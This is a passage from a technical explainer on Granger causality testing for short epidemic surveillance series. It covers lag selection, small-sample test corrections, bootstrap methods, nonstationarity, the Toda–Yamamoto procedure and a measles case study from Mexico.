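The first term measures the remaining error. $\hat\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals, and its determinant summarises the error of all the equations in one number. The second term penalises the $q^2$ coefficients that each lag adds. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets $c_T=2$, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets $c_T=\ln T$. The analyst calculates the criterion for each lag order up to some maximum and picks the order with the lowest value.

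With two series and 50 usable weeks, adding a lag improves the AIC only if it reduces the determinant of the residual covariance matrix by more than 15%. For the BIC, the threshold is 27%. In large samples, the AIC would be lower for a model with one useless extra lag than for the correct model about 9% of the time. The same large-sample calculation with the BIC's 50-week penalty gives about 0.4%. Overfitting is more likely in small samples because chance reductions in the determinant grow as degrees of freedom run out, and the penalty does not account for this, as Bruns and Stern (2015) explain in *Meta-Granger Causality Testing*. A version of the AIC corrected for small samples has existed since 1989, but few Granger studies use it.

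Bruns and Stern simulated studies like those common in economics, where annual data give a few dozen observations. In a typical setting, the middle 80% of the studies had between 31 and 53 observations. Each study analysed two series with a true lag order of three, in which the first series caused the second but not the reverse, and chose between one and five lags. The AIC often chose too many lags and the BIC tended to choose too few, although both chose too many when degrees of freedom were scarce. In the direction with no causation, p-values became smaller as the chosen number of lags grew, so the overfitted models produced too many false positives. Models with too few lags gave p-values that were too large.

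The simulated series were nonstationary, and Bruns and Stern tested them with the Toda–Yamamoto procedure, a Granger test designed for such data. The errors may differ in size for stationary series, but the mechanism is the same because it depends only on the number of coefficients and observations.

Analysts can make this worse by choosing among the results. Suppose the agency tests a useless indicator with one, two, three and four lags and reports any significant result. Each test gives a false positive 5% of the time, but at least one of them does so about 10% of the time, even with a very long series. The rate stays below 20% because the four tests share most of their information.

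Bruns and Stern also simulated researchers looking for evidence of a false theory. Each researcher fitted one model with the AIC and another with the BIC, and published the more significant result. Depending on the run, anywhere from none to all of them also tried new data, such as another country or period, until they found a p-value below 5%. When all of them did so, every published study supported the false theory. An epidemiologist can similarly choose among many treatment plants, viruses, age groups and seasons.

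A *meta-regression*, which analyses the results of many studies together, can sometimes show that a literature's significant results come from overfitting. Bruns and Stern convert each study's p-value into a score that rises with significance, and regress the scores on the square root of the studies' degrees of freedom and on their lag lengths. Larger studies should give more significant results if an effect is real, but otherwise significance should be unrelated to size once the regression accounts for overfitting. In the simulations, this method wrongly found an effect in about 5% of cases or fewer. Bruns and Stern then applied it to the many papers on energy use and economic output, which contained more significant results than chance would produce. They found no evidence of a genuine relation and attributed the excess to overfitting.

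The agency can avoid most of this by fixing the lag order before it sees the test results. Clinical knowledge of how long patients shed virus before they reach hospital may justify a lag of two or three weeks. If the agency wants to test several lag orders, it can divide the 5% threshold by the number tested, though this somewhat reduces the test's power.

A lag order that is right for the full regression is usually too short for the restricted one. Gutknecht and Barnett (2019) point out in *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* that when an indicator helps predict the target, the restricted regression generally needs infinitely many lags, because the target's distant past contains information about the omitted indicator. Stopping at $p$ lags inflates the restricted regression's error and makes the indicator's contribution look too large. Adding lags reduces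 this bias but makes the estimate noisier. An alternative is to fit only the full model and derive the restricted error from its coefficients. Gutknecht and Barnett worked out the distribution of this estimator under the null hypothesis, but that distribution depends on the unknown true coefficients, and their test is valid only in large samples.

### Wald, likelihood-ratio and score tests

Software packages report different versions of the Granger test, and with few observations the choice can decide whether a result is significant. Three of them compare a statistic with the chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. For one equation with normally distributed errors, they are

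$$W=T\,\frac{RSS_R-RSS_F}{RSS_F},\qquad LR=T\ln\frac{RSS_R}{RSS_F},\qquad S=T\,\frac{RSS_R-RSS_F}{RSS_R}.$$

The Wald statistic $W$ uses the full regression to measure how far the indicator's coefficients lie from zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic $LR$ compares how well the full and restricted regressions fit. The score statistic $S$ uses the restricted regression to measure how much the fit would improve if the indicator's coefficients were not fixed at zero. The three nearly agree in large samples, but $W$ is always the largest and $S$ the smallest.

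In the agency's example, with residual sums of squares of 100 and 85 and 50 usable weeks, $W$ is 8.8, $LR$ is 8.1 and $S$ is 7.5. The corresponding p-values are 1.2%, 1.7% and 2.4%, compared with 2.6% from the F-test.

The differences grow with the number of lags because the chi-square distribution does not account for the coefficients the regression estimates. The next table shows how often each chi-square test would report a useless indicator as significant in 52 weeks of data, assuming the F-distribution is exactly right.

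| Lags | F-test | Score | Likelihood ratio | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 8 | 5% | 11% | 23% | 34% |

The simplest correction is to use the F-distribution. *Granger causality test for heteroskedastic and structural-break time series* (2023) notes that the F-test is a Wald test. The F-test estimates the error variance by dividing the residual sum of squares by the degrees of freedom instead of by $T$, and it uses the F-distribution's threshold. Some programs make only the first change and keep the chi-square threshold, which gives a false positive rate of about 7% with four lags.

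In *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors*, Carlos-Sandberg and Clack (2019) generated 1,000 sets of three related series for each of many sample sizes and tested for links that did not exist. The likelihood-ratio test found more of these false links than the Wald and score tests at sample sizes up to 75, and the three tests converged at about 100 observations. They could not distinguish the Wald and score tests at any size, although the formulas above put the Wald test furthest from the score test. Correcting the Wald statistic for degrees of freedom may explain this result, because it brings the two tests close together.

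The likelihood-ratio test also missed fewer real links at about 25 observations, as expected from a test that rejects more easily. Carlos-Sandberg and Clack used significance levels of 20% and 30%, chosen to balance false links against missed ones, so their results rank the tests but do not show how each performs at the usual 5%.

According to Gutknecht and Barnett, the error of the chi-square approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. Counts may need even longer series. *Granger Causality for Mixed Time Series Generalized Linear Models* (2024) describes a model that pairs a series of counts with a series of positive continuous values, much like admissions and virus concentrations. The model's likelihood-ratio test had satisfactory false positive rates in 1,000 simulations with 1,000 or 2,000 observations, but the paper urges caution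 with small samples. The shortest series it simulated had 500 observations.

### Bootstrap and exact tests

The F-distribution is also an approximation because the regression includes the target's own past. In theory, the F-test is exact when the explanatory variables are unrelated to all the errors. Last week's admissions contain last week's error, so they cannot meet this condition. The resulting inaccuracy is small when autocorrelation is weak and grows as the series changes more slowly.

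A bootstrap test replaces the theoretical distribution with a simulated one:

1. Fit the VAR with the indicator's coefficients in the target equation set to zero. Leave the indicator's own equation unrestricted.
2. Use the fitted model to generate many artificial pairs of series of the original length. The errors can come from a normal distribution (a *parametric bootstrap*) or from random draws of the model's own residuals (a *residual bootstrap*). Drawing both residuals from the same week preserves any correlation between them.
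3. Calculate the test statistic for each artificial pair.
4. Calculate the p-value from the number of artificial statistics that are at least as large as the real one, as in a surrogate test.

This avoids the problem that makes shifted surrogates unsuitable, because the artificial wastewater series can still depend on past admissions.

*Finite-sample simulation-based inference in VAR models* (Dufour and Jouini, 2005) compares a parametric bootstrap with the chi-square likelihood-ratio test on simulated series with no causal link. Each series was random noise passed through a first-order autoregressive filter with $\phi=0.9$, once for each lag in the model. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 trials in which each test falsely found a link between two series at the 5% level.

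| Lags | 50 observations: chi-square | Bootstrap | 100 observations: chi-square | Bootstrap | 300 observations: chi-square | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 18.9 | 34.4 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 4.8 |

With four lags and 50 observations, the usual test found a false link 57% of the time. Using the F-distribution would correct only part of this. The earlier calculation, which assumes that the F-distribution is right, puts the likelihood-ratio test's false positive rate at only about 10% with four lags. The rest comes from the persistence of the series, because noise that has passed through the same filter four times varies very smoothly. Cliff and colleagues likewise found that filtering inflated the false positives of Granger tests. Unsmoothed weekly admissions are probably less persistent than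 this, so the rows for one and two lags may be a better guide for them. The row for four lags is probably closer to heavily smoothed data.

Adding series increased false positives. With four series, four lags and 50 observations, the chi-square test gave false positives in 93.5% of trials and the bootstrap in 49.5%.

The bootstrap is much better than the chi-square test, but inaccuracies in the fitted model affect its results. Autocorrelation estimates from short series tend to be too low, so the artificial series vary less smoothly than the real ones and produce fewer large statistics by chance. Drawing the errors from the residuals instead of a normal distribution does not solve this. Dufour and Jouini tried both kinds of bootstrap with a test designed for possibly nonstationary series, and at 50 observations and four lags the false positive rate was 16.1% with normal errors and 15.9% with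 residuals.

Their solution, the *maximized Monte Carlo test*, allows for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The analyst repeats the simulation for many other sets of coefficients that satisfy the null hypothesis, calculates a p-value for each, and reports the largest. If the search includes the true coefficients, the reported p-value is at least as large as the p-value for those coefficients. The false positive rate therefore cannot exceed 5%, however short the series. The analyst can begin with the ordinary bootstrap and stop if its p-value is above 5%, since the maximum cannot be lower.

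In a further set of 1,000 trials with two series, four lags and 50 observations, the false positive rates were 60.1% for the chi-square test, 18.6% for the bootstrap and 4.4% for the maximized test. The maximized test can be very conservative, giving a false positive in only 0.4% of trials with 30 observations and one lag. In that setting, it still detected a real link 70% of the time when the indicator's previous value affected the target with a coefficient of 0.1. Such persistent series swing widely, so even a small coefficient has a large effect, and the 70% detection rate is therefore less encouraging for an agency with a weak indicator.

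The guarantee also holds only if the data fit the lag order and error distribution that the analyst specifies, though the variances and correlation of the errors can be left unknown. It does not cover a lag order that the analyst picked after looking at the results, or outbreaks whose growth does not follow a linear regression. The search is also slow, because the p-value changes in jumps as the coefficients vary and standard optimisation methods fail. In their experiments, Dufour and Jouini searched a wide range around the fitted values, not every possible value, and used 99 simulations for each candidate.

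None of these methods can make up for a lack of data. *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* (2019) presents a method that tests one indicator while selecting which of many other series to control for. In simulations with 10 to 100 series and 50 to 500 observations, a finite-sample adjustment greatly reduced the false positives, but the paper states that high power should not be expected from large systems when the series are short. It attributes the apparently high power of an ordinary test in such systems to false positives, since a test that rejects the null hypothesis in nearly every case will also detect nearly every real effect.

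### Machine-learning tests

All the tests described so far assume that the target depends linearly on the past. Neural networks and other flexible methods can drop this assumption, but they need far more data and introduce other errors.

Hui, Liu and Song (2025), in *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality*, first show how a simple approach fails. This approach trains a neural network to predict admissions from past admissions, then checks whether the network's errors are related to past wastewater readings. If they are, the readings seem to contain extra information. But the network never learns the relation between past and current admissions perfectly, so its errors still contain some of what past admissions could have explained.

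In simulations with two unrelated series and five lags, this naive test rejected the true null hypothesis 15.1% of the time with 1,000 observations and 32.1% with 2,000. The rate rose with more data because the random noise in the test statistic shrank faster than the network's systematic error, so that error more often led to a false finding of causation.

Hui and colleagues' *doubly robust* test adds a second network, which predicts past wastewater readings from past admissions. The test subtracts this prediction from the readings and checks whether the remainder is related to the first network's errors. The bias now depends on the product of the two networks' errors. When both errors are small, their product is much smaller than either, so the bias shrinks fast enough for the test to work. The test sets its significance threshold by repeatedly multiplying the terms of the statistic by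 random numbers, which avoids retraining the networks.

The corrected test's false positive rate stayed between 3.8% and 5.9% in all the simulations, which used 500, 1,000 or 2,000 observations and one to five lags. The test also detected several kinds of nonlinear effect. With 500 observations, its power was at least 99% with one lag, but with five lags it ranged from 41% to 87%, depending on the form of the relation. Collecting 500 weekly observations takes nearly ten years. Collecting 500 daily observations takes about 16 months, but successive days carry overlapping information.

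Shi and Shah (2026), in *Conditional Independence Testing in Time Series*, test whether the target's next value depends in any way on the indicator's history, given the target's own history and any other series the analyst includes. Like the doubly robust test, their method uses two predictions, both based only on the target's history and the other included series. The first is of the target, and the second is of features of the indicator's past, such as its values at several lags and their squares. The test multiplies the two sets of errors week by week and adds up the products, which average zero under the null hypothesis.

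Analysts can use any regression method for the two predictions, and the relations may change over time. The test requires that the predictions become accurate quickly enough as the data grow, that dependence between distant observations fades, and that removing a short stretch of data barely changes the fitted models. These conditions describe what happens as a series becomes very long, so meeting them does not ensure that the test is reliable with 52 weeks of data.

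The simulations by Shi and Shah also show that a linear test with the wrong model can give false positives even on a long series. They generated 2,500 observations of two series that both depended on the same nonlinear function of the target's past. In the null case, the indicator had no effect on the target. The ordinary F-test, a VAR-based test and a version designed to tolerate changing error variance all detected a link far more than 5% of the time, because the linear regression could not remove the shared nonlinear part. The new test's false positive rate stayed at the intended level.

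They then applied it to glucose and activity measurements taken every five minutes from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. The shortest series had 3,231 usable observations, which would take 62 years to collect at one per week.

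## Trends, epidemic waves and other nonstationary series

The calculations so far for 52 weeks of data assume that wastewater levels and admissions fluctuate around fixed means. Real surveillance series trend and surge, and two such series can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, reported a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England, using annual figures from 1866 to 1911. Both series fell over the period. For 46 independent observations, that correlation would be more than six standard errors from zero. Yule rejected some statisticians' explanation that a "time-factor" influences both series, because time as such causes nothing. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer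 record, and that the usual standard-error formula badly understated how common such flukes are. The formula assumes that observations are independent, whereas the marriage figures fell for years on end.

To see how large the error could be, Yule took two sine waves of the same period, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is exactly zero. Over a very short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. The most common correlations are still near ±0.88 when the record covers three-tenths of a cycle, and near ±0.68 when it covers half a cycle. In these short records, the true value of zero is the least common result.

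A record that covers only one epidemic wave has the same weakness. Because the analyst also shifts one curve in time relative to the other, two unrelated waves of similar width will line up almost perfectly at some lag.

The same thing happens with purely random series, not only with sine waves. In a *random walk*, each value equals the previous value plus new noise, $x_t=x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. This is the first-order autoregressive series with $\phi=1$, which has a *unit root*. A random walk has no mean to return to, so it can drift up or down for a long time. If both series are random walks, the earlier formula for the effective sample size gives zero, however long the record.

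In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The usual test was significant at the 5% level for about three-quarters of the pairs. Peter Phillips explained the result in 1986. *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) summarises his explanation, which is that the t and F statistics in such regressions grow without limit as the sample grows. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) credits Phillips with finding the limiting distributions.

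The reason is easiest to see from the t-statistic for a correlation $r$:

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

When two unrelated series consist of independent observations, their correlation $r$ shrinks towards zero at the same rate as $\sqrt n$ grows, so $t$ stays within its usual range. The correlation between two unrelated random walks does not shrink as the series get longer, so $t$ grows with $\sqrt n$. A correlation of 0.5 gives a $t$ of 4.1 with 52 weeks of data and 13 with ten years of weekly data, and it is no rarer in the longer record.

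Ernst and colleagues showed that the correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, a result they derived exactly for the continuous version of the walk. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83, compared with ±0.02 for independent observations. With that spread, about two-thirds of unrelated pairs would fall outside the agency's usual band of ±0.27 at 52 weeks, somewhat fewer than in Granger and Newbold's 100 trials. With ten years of weekly data, the band is narrower and nearly nine in ten would fall outside it.

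Ernst and colleagues call this "volatile" correlation to distinguish it from correlation caused by a third series that drives the other two. The distinction matters to a forecaster because a correlation due to a common driver may well hold in the next wave, while there is no reason to expect a volatile one to.

Nonstationarity distorts Granger tests less than plain correlations, because the regression includes the target's own past values. In a random walk, last week's value accounts for most of the current value, so the indicator has much less drift left to explain. But the test statistic still does not follow the F or chi-square distribution, and the false positive rate remains too high.

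### Testing for a unit root

Many analysts therefore test each series for a unit root first. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test regresses the weekly change on the previous level:

$$\Delta x_t=a+\gamma x_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i\,\Delta x_{t-i}+e_t,$$

where $\Delta x_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$. If the series returns to a mean, high values tend to precede falls and $\gamma$ is negative. If it has a unit root, $\gamma$ is zero, which is the null hypothesis. The t-statistic for $\gamma$ does not follow the usual distribution in that case, so the 5% threshold is about −2.9, not −1.7.

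The KPSS (Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin) test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary. It uses $S_t$, the running total of weekly deviations from the mean, which stays fairly small if the series is stationary and builds up if it wanders. The statistic is $\sum S_t^2/(n^2\hat\sigma^2)$, and the test rejects stationarity at the 5% level when it exceeds about 0.46. The variance estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ has to allow for autocorrelation, and with a few dozen points the result can depend on how many weeks of autocorrelation the analyst includes.

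The ADF and KPSS tests both have low power on short series. If the agency's admissions are stationary with $\phi=0.8$, an ADF test on 52 weeks will reject the unit root only about a third of the time, and with $\phi=0.9$ only about one time in eight. A failure to reject is therefore the likely result whether or not the series has a unit root. Similarly, the KPSS test may fail to reject stationarity because there is too little data.

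Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023), in *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs*, list further weaknesses of unit-root tests, whose outcome they call "ambiguous at best". The result can change with the lag length or the decision to include a time trend, and what looks like the same test can give different answers in different R packages. Seasonal adjustment, outliers and sudden shifts in level also affect the result.

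### Why an epidemic wave fits neither model

Even if the tests were perfect, the agency would still have to choose between two descriptions that both fit an epidemic wave badly.

An epidemic wave is nonstationary, but it doesn't behave like a random walk. A random walk is as likely to rise next week as to fall, whatever it did last week, whereas an epidemic that has grown for four weeks will probably grow in the fifth. Growth slows and then reverses when enough people have become immune or have changed their behaviour, and case numbers, unlike a random walk, can't fall below zero.

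A unit root means a coefficient of 1 on the previous value, but during steady growth the coefficient is larger. If admissions rise by 50% a week, then $x_t=1.5\,x_{t-1}$. Statisticians call such a series *explosive*. During the decline the coefficient drops below 1. A regression with fixed coefficients fitted to the whole wave averages the two phases. The theory of Hecq and colleagues, like most theory for testing with unit roots, allows for random walks but not explosive series.

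Taking logarithms helps by turning constant growth of 50% a week into a straight line that climbs by 0.41 a week. The weekly change in the logarithm is the growth rate. But over a single wave, the growth rate is positive for months and then negative for months, so it has no stable mean either.

Prewhitening also assumes stability. Zhang (2026), in *Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series*, notes that when autocorrelation changes over time, a single fitted autoregression no longer recovers the underlying noise. In his simulations, tests based on this kind of filtering did not keep their stated false positive rate. His test skips the filter and compares only pairs of weeks far enough apart for short-term autocorrelation to have faded. It requires a long record and assumes that each series has a mean of zero throughout, which rules out an unadjusted epidemic wave.

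### Differencing

The usual way to handle a unit root is to replace each series with its weekly changes. This solves the problem for random walks, because the changes are noise terms that are independent from week to week. Ernst and colleagues note that the correlation between the changes tends to zero as the record grows. Taking the changes helps much less with raw epidemic counts. When a series grows by 50% a week, its weekly changes do too, so the analyst has to take logarithms before taking the changes.

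Like prewhitening, differencing amplifies measurement noise. Suppose that wastewater and admissions, once aligned at the true lead, share a signal with a variance of 1 and a week-to-week autocorrelation of 0.9. Each series also has its own noise, independent from week to week, with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between them is then $1/1.25=0.8$. The weekly change in the signal has a variance of only $2(1-0.9)=0.2$, because the signal moves slowly, while the change in the noise has a variance of $2\times0.25=0.5$. The correlation between the differenced series is $0.2/0.7\approx0.29$. This is right at the edge of the agency's band, so the test would miss a real and strong relation about half the time.

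The differenced regression also discards any information in the levels. Two wandering series are *cointegrated* if some combination of them is stationary, as when a dog and its owner both wander but never get far apart. Wastewater levels and admissions might be cointegrated, since infections drive both. If so, an unusually high wastewater level relative to admissions would suggest that admissions are about to rise. Hecq and colleagues warn that differencing removes this long-run relation, and with it some of the predictive links the analyst was looking for.

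Differencing a stationary series adds negative autocorrelation that a short autoregression can't easily capture. With 52 weeks of data, the ADF test can't reliably distinguish a stationary series from one with a unit root, so the agency has a substantial chance of making this mistake.

Econometricians have often tested for cointegration first, then run the Granger test either on differences or on an *error-correction model*, which adds the gap between the levels to the differenced regression. Clarke and Mirza, in *Some Finite Sample Results on Testing for Granger Noncausality*, surveyed 218 applied papers, 173 of which had tested for cointegration. They then simulated three versions of this sequence of tests on ten types of system, with 50 to 400 observations and 5,000 trials for each setting.

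This chain of tests can produce many false positives. In one system, the trials paired a stationary series with an unrelated random walk and tested whether the random walk helped to predict the stationary series. All three versions of the Granger test found a link in more than 40% of trials at every sample size. The first step often wrongly found cointegration, and because cointegration implies that at least one series helps to predict the other, this error led to false positives in the Granger test.

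### The Toda–Yamamoto procedure

Toda and Yamamoto proposed a way round these pretests in 1995. Dolado and Lütkepohl published much the same idea a year later. The analyst keeps the series in levels and adds lags that the test ignores:

1. Decide on $d$, the highest *order of integration* among the series, meaning the number of times the analyst would have to difference the worst-behaved one to make it stationary. A random walk has $d=1$.
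2. Choose the lag order $p$ as for an ordinary VAR.
3. Fit the VAR to the undifferenced series with $p+d$ lags.
4. Test whether the indicator's first $p$ coefficients are all zero, and leave the last $d$ out of the test. Compare the Wald statistic with the chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom.

If the agency chooses $p=2$ and $d=1$, it fits three lags and tests two. The regression then has 49 usable weeks and seven coefficients, which leaves 42 degrees of freedom.

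Hecq and colleagues show why the untested lag helps with a small example. Let the target depend on the indicator's previous value, and let the indicator follow a first-order series that may or may not have a unit root:

$$y_t=\beta x_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad x_t=\rho x_{t-1}+v_t.$$

If the analyst adds $x_{t-2}$ to the first equation, its true coefficient is zero. But $x_{t-1}$ equals $\rho x_{t-2}+v_{t-1}$, so we can rewrite the equation as

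$$y_t=\beta v_{t-1}+\beta\rho\,x_{t-2}+u_t.$$

The estimate of $\beta$ now depends on $v_{t-1}$, the new noise in the indicator, which is stationary even when the indicator isn't. The untested term $x_{t-2}$ absorbs the nonstationary part. In effect the regression differences the indicator as much as needed, so the analyst never has to decide whether it has a unit root. Overestimating $d$ reduces power somewhat but does not invalidate the test. Hecq and colleagues suggest $d=2$ even for series that probably have only one unit root, because it improved their test in simulations where autocorrelation was strong beyond the first lag.

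The extra lag can reduce power considerably when data are scarce. Once $x_{t-2}$ is in the regression, only the part of $x_{t-1}$ that $x_{t-2}$ cannot predict helps to reveal an effect. For a stationary first-order autoregressive indicator, that part is $1-\phi^2$ of the variance, or 75% if $\phi=0.5$ and 36% if $\phi=0.8$. If $\phi=0.8$, a test with the extra lag on the agency's 52 weeks of data could have as little power as a test without it on 19 weeks.

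### The record in small samples

The procedure still relies on a large-sample result, the chi-square distribution in step 4. Hacker and Hatemi-J (2006), in *Tests for causality between integrated variables using asymptotic and bootstrap distributions*, found that the test rejects the null at the wrong rate in small samples and that a bootstrap reduces the error. They assumed that the analyst knows the right lag order. Hacker and Hatemi-J (2010), in *A Bootstrap Test for Causality with Endogenous Lag Length Choice*, repeated the simulations but used the Bayesian criterion to choose the lag order in each trial, as an analyst would in practice. They used 40 observations and 1,000 trials for each setting. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the test found a link between unrelated series at the 5% level.

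| Unrelated series | Critical value | No extra lag | One extra lag | Two extra lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit root, true lag order 1 | Chi-square | 14.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| | Bootstrap | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| One unit root, true lag order 2 | Chi-square | 16.8 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| | Bootstrap | 9.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Two unit roots, true lag order 2 | Chi-square | 27.0 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| | Bootstrap | 9.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

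The extra lag removes most of the excess false positives, and the bootstrap removes most of the rest. The last two rows show the risk of setting $d$ too low. If the series need differencing twice but the analyst sets $d = 1$, the chi-square test gives three times as many false positives as intended.

Hacker and Hatemi-J also measured how much power the test loses when it includes an unnecessary lag. In stationary series with $\phi=0.5$ and a real effect of 0.3, the bootstrap test detected the effect in 50% of trials with no extra lag, 40% with one and 35% with two. The first drop is almost exactly the size expected from losing a quarter of the indicator's variance. For random walks, which need the extra lag, the test detected an effect of the same size in 35% of trials.

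Clarke and Mirza compared the procedure with the chains of pretests. Its false positive rate varied least of the methods they tried, although all of them rejected too often, particularly when the errors were autocorrelated. With 50 observations, the extra lag cut power by about 17% in one two-series system and by as much as 52% in one three-series system, compared with a simpler test without it, in settings where the simpler test was valid. The loss mostly disappeared with 100 observations, but took about 200 to become minor when each series helped to predict the other. They recommend the procedure over pretesting unless causality may run in both directions.

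An earlier simulation study by Zapata and Rambaldi (1997) tested several of the same systems, but with a lag order that was either correct or wrong by exactly one. Clarke and Mirza report that this exaggerates the false-positive rate in at least one case. With 50 observations from a cointegrated system of three series, fitting one lag too many produced more false positives than choosing the lag order from the data by the Bayesian criterion. In another system, Zapata and Rambaldi's figures for one lag too few understated the test's power. The procedure's measured performance therefore depends partly on how the analyst chooses $p$.

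Extra lags can thus make the test more or less reliable, depending on whether they are tested. A lag that is in the model but not tested accounts for the unit root and uses up a few degrees of freedom. Each tested lag adds a coefficient that can look important by chance. *Application of bootstrap methods in investigation of size of the Granger causality* (Lach, 2010) measured this effect with three unrelated random walks of 40 observations. The false positive rate was 6.1% with one tested lag and one untested, and 10.6% with two tested lags, one more than the series needed. With 100 observations, the rate for two tested lags fell to 5.6%. The Akaike criterion often picks too many lags in short series, so the higher rate may be more realistic for a year of surveillance data.

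Lach also made the standard deviation of the errors double halfway through the series, as can easily happen in a growing epidemic. The chi-square test's false positive rate rose to between 12% and 15% with the correct lag order, and to between 14% and 20% when the test included one lag too many. The bootstrap usually helped, but its false positive rate was still 14% in the worst case. In some systems with highly correlated errors, it rejected too rarely, in only 2% to 3% of trials. Using more bootstrap samples didn't reliably fix either problem.

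### Measles in Mexico, 2025–2026

In *Population-level measles RT–PCR cycle threshold values and their relationships with disease severity*, De Arcos-Jiménez, Quintero-Salgado and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a measles outbreak. They asked whether the weekly median *quantification cycle* (Cq) falls before a rise in cases, hospitalisations or the effective reproduction number, which is the average number of people each case infects. Cq is the number of rounds of copying a laboratory needs to detect the virus's genetic material, so a low value means a lot of virus. When an outbreak is growing, more of the people tested in a given week may be recently infected, which should lower the typical Cq.

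The study used 10,910 Cq values and 11,735 confirmed cases from two states, but for a question about timing, these amounted to only three waves, two in Chihuahua (17 and 27 weeks) and one in Jalisco (38 weeks).

ADF and KPSS tests on 13 weekly variables in each wave classed only four of the 39 combinations as stationary in levels, none of them from the two longer waves. After one difference, 16 were classed as stationary. Either the remaining 23 need $d=2$ or the tests had too little data to recognise them as stationary, and the series are too short to tell which. For example, the Jalisco Cq series was not among the four classed as stationary in levels, yet the automatic model selection used for prewhitening treated it as pure noise around a constant mean.

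The researchers used the Toda–Yamamoto procedure with $d=1$ and required at least five observations per coefficient. Even with $p=1$, each equation has five coefficients, an intercept and two lags of each of the two series. The longest unbroken run in Chihuahua's first wave was 12 weeks, which would leave ten usable weeks, or two per coefficient, so they did not fit a model to it. The second wave gave 4.6 observations per coefficient, just under the limit, so they reported its results as descriptive only. They used only the Jalisco wave for inference.

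None of Jalisco's 12 tests was significant at the 5% level. The smallest p-value, 0.090, was for the reproduction number based on laboratory-positive cases. With standard errors that allow for autocorrelation and changing variance, it fell to 0.044 and was the only one of the 12 below 0.05, but with $d=2$ it was 0.175. Ordinary Granger tests on differenced data agreed with the procedure in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were significant results from the wave that was too short for inference.

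The cross-correlations look much stronger, but the researchers had picked the lag with the most negative correlation, and shared trends accounted for much of the relation with case numbers. In Jalisco, case numbers had a correlation of −0.57 with the Cq nine weeks earlier. In Chihuahua's second wave, the reproduction number had a correlation of −0.75 with the Cq eight weeks earlier. In a regression on the Jalisco data that adjusted for the age and sex of those tested, adding a straight-line time trend shrank the estimated effect on hospitalisations to about one case per cycle, compared with nine in a simple regression. The estimated effect on confirmed cases fell from 122 per cycle to 45, with an interval that included zero.

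The result for the reproduction number was more robust. The estimated effect roughly halved, but its interval still excluded zero. The researchers attribute the difference to momentum. The VAR models explained 70% to 90% of the variation in counts, mostly through the previous week's value, but only 6% to 47% of the variation in the reproduction number. Unlike the reproduction number, counts also grow explosively in the rising phase, which the theory behind the test excludes.

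The lack of a significant Granger result isn't strong evidence that the Cq has no predictive value. The Akaike criterion chose one or two lags throughout, so the tests could not detect an effect seven to nine weeks later. In Jalisco, the correlation between the Cq and the following week's cases was practically zero. A model with nine lags would need 19 coefficients, too many to estimate reliably from 38 weeks of data. The researchers also fitted a simpler regression with one past value of the outcome and the Cq at the chosen lag. Four of the 24 coefficients were significant, three of them for the reproduction number. Because they chose the lag using the same data, they do not treat this as a Granger test.

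They also checked whether the Cq improved forecasts of weeks that the model had not seen. When they fixed the lag in advance from the full data and gave every predictor the same delay, the Cq improved forecasts in 32 of 54 configurations. When they chose the lag from the training weeks alone, it did so in 20 of 65. Only forecasts of the reproduction number for Chihuahua's two waves combined improved consistently, with errors 34% to 55% smaller. The lag chosen from the training weeks for that series was two weeks, whereas the cross-correlation had suggested eight.

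## Estimating the length of a lead

Two series can be clearly related even when the lag between them is hard to estimate from the data, as in Chihuahua, where the estimated lags of two and eight weeks conflict. Published leads of wastewater over COVID-19 cases range from about 1 to 28 days, according to *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* (2026). Some of that spread probably comes from differences in how analysts estimate leads.

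A wastewater series that matches infections on the same day will also correlate with later infections, because infections this week resemble infections two weeks from now. Correlation with later infections is therefore not enough to show a lead. In *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* (2025), the association between virus concentration and infections was strongest with no shift, then weakened until it lost significance at 18 days. The paper concludes that wastewater can give up to 17 days' warning, but the best estimate of the lead from these results is zero.

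### Why steady growth hides the lead

Suppose wastewater levels grow exponentially at rate $g$, so that $x_t=Ae^{gt}$, and admissions follow $\ell$ weeks later, so that $y_t=Be^{g(t-\ell)}$. If the agency slides one series along the other by $k$ weeks and takes logarithms,

$$\ln y_{t+k}=\ln x_t+\left[\ln\frac{B}{A}+g(k-\ell)\right].$$

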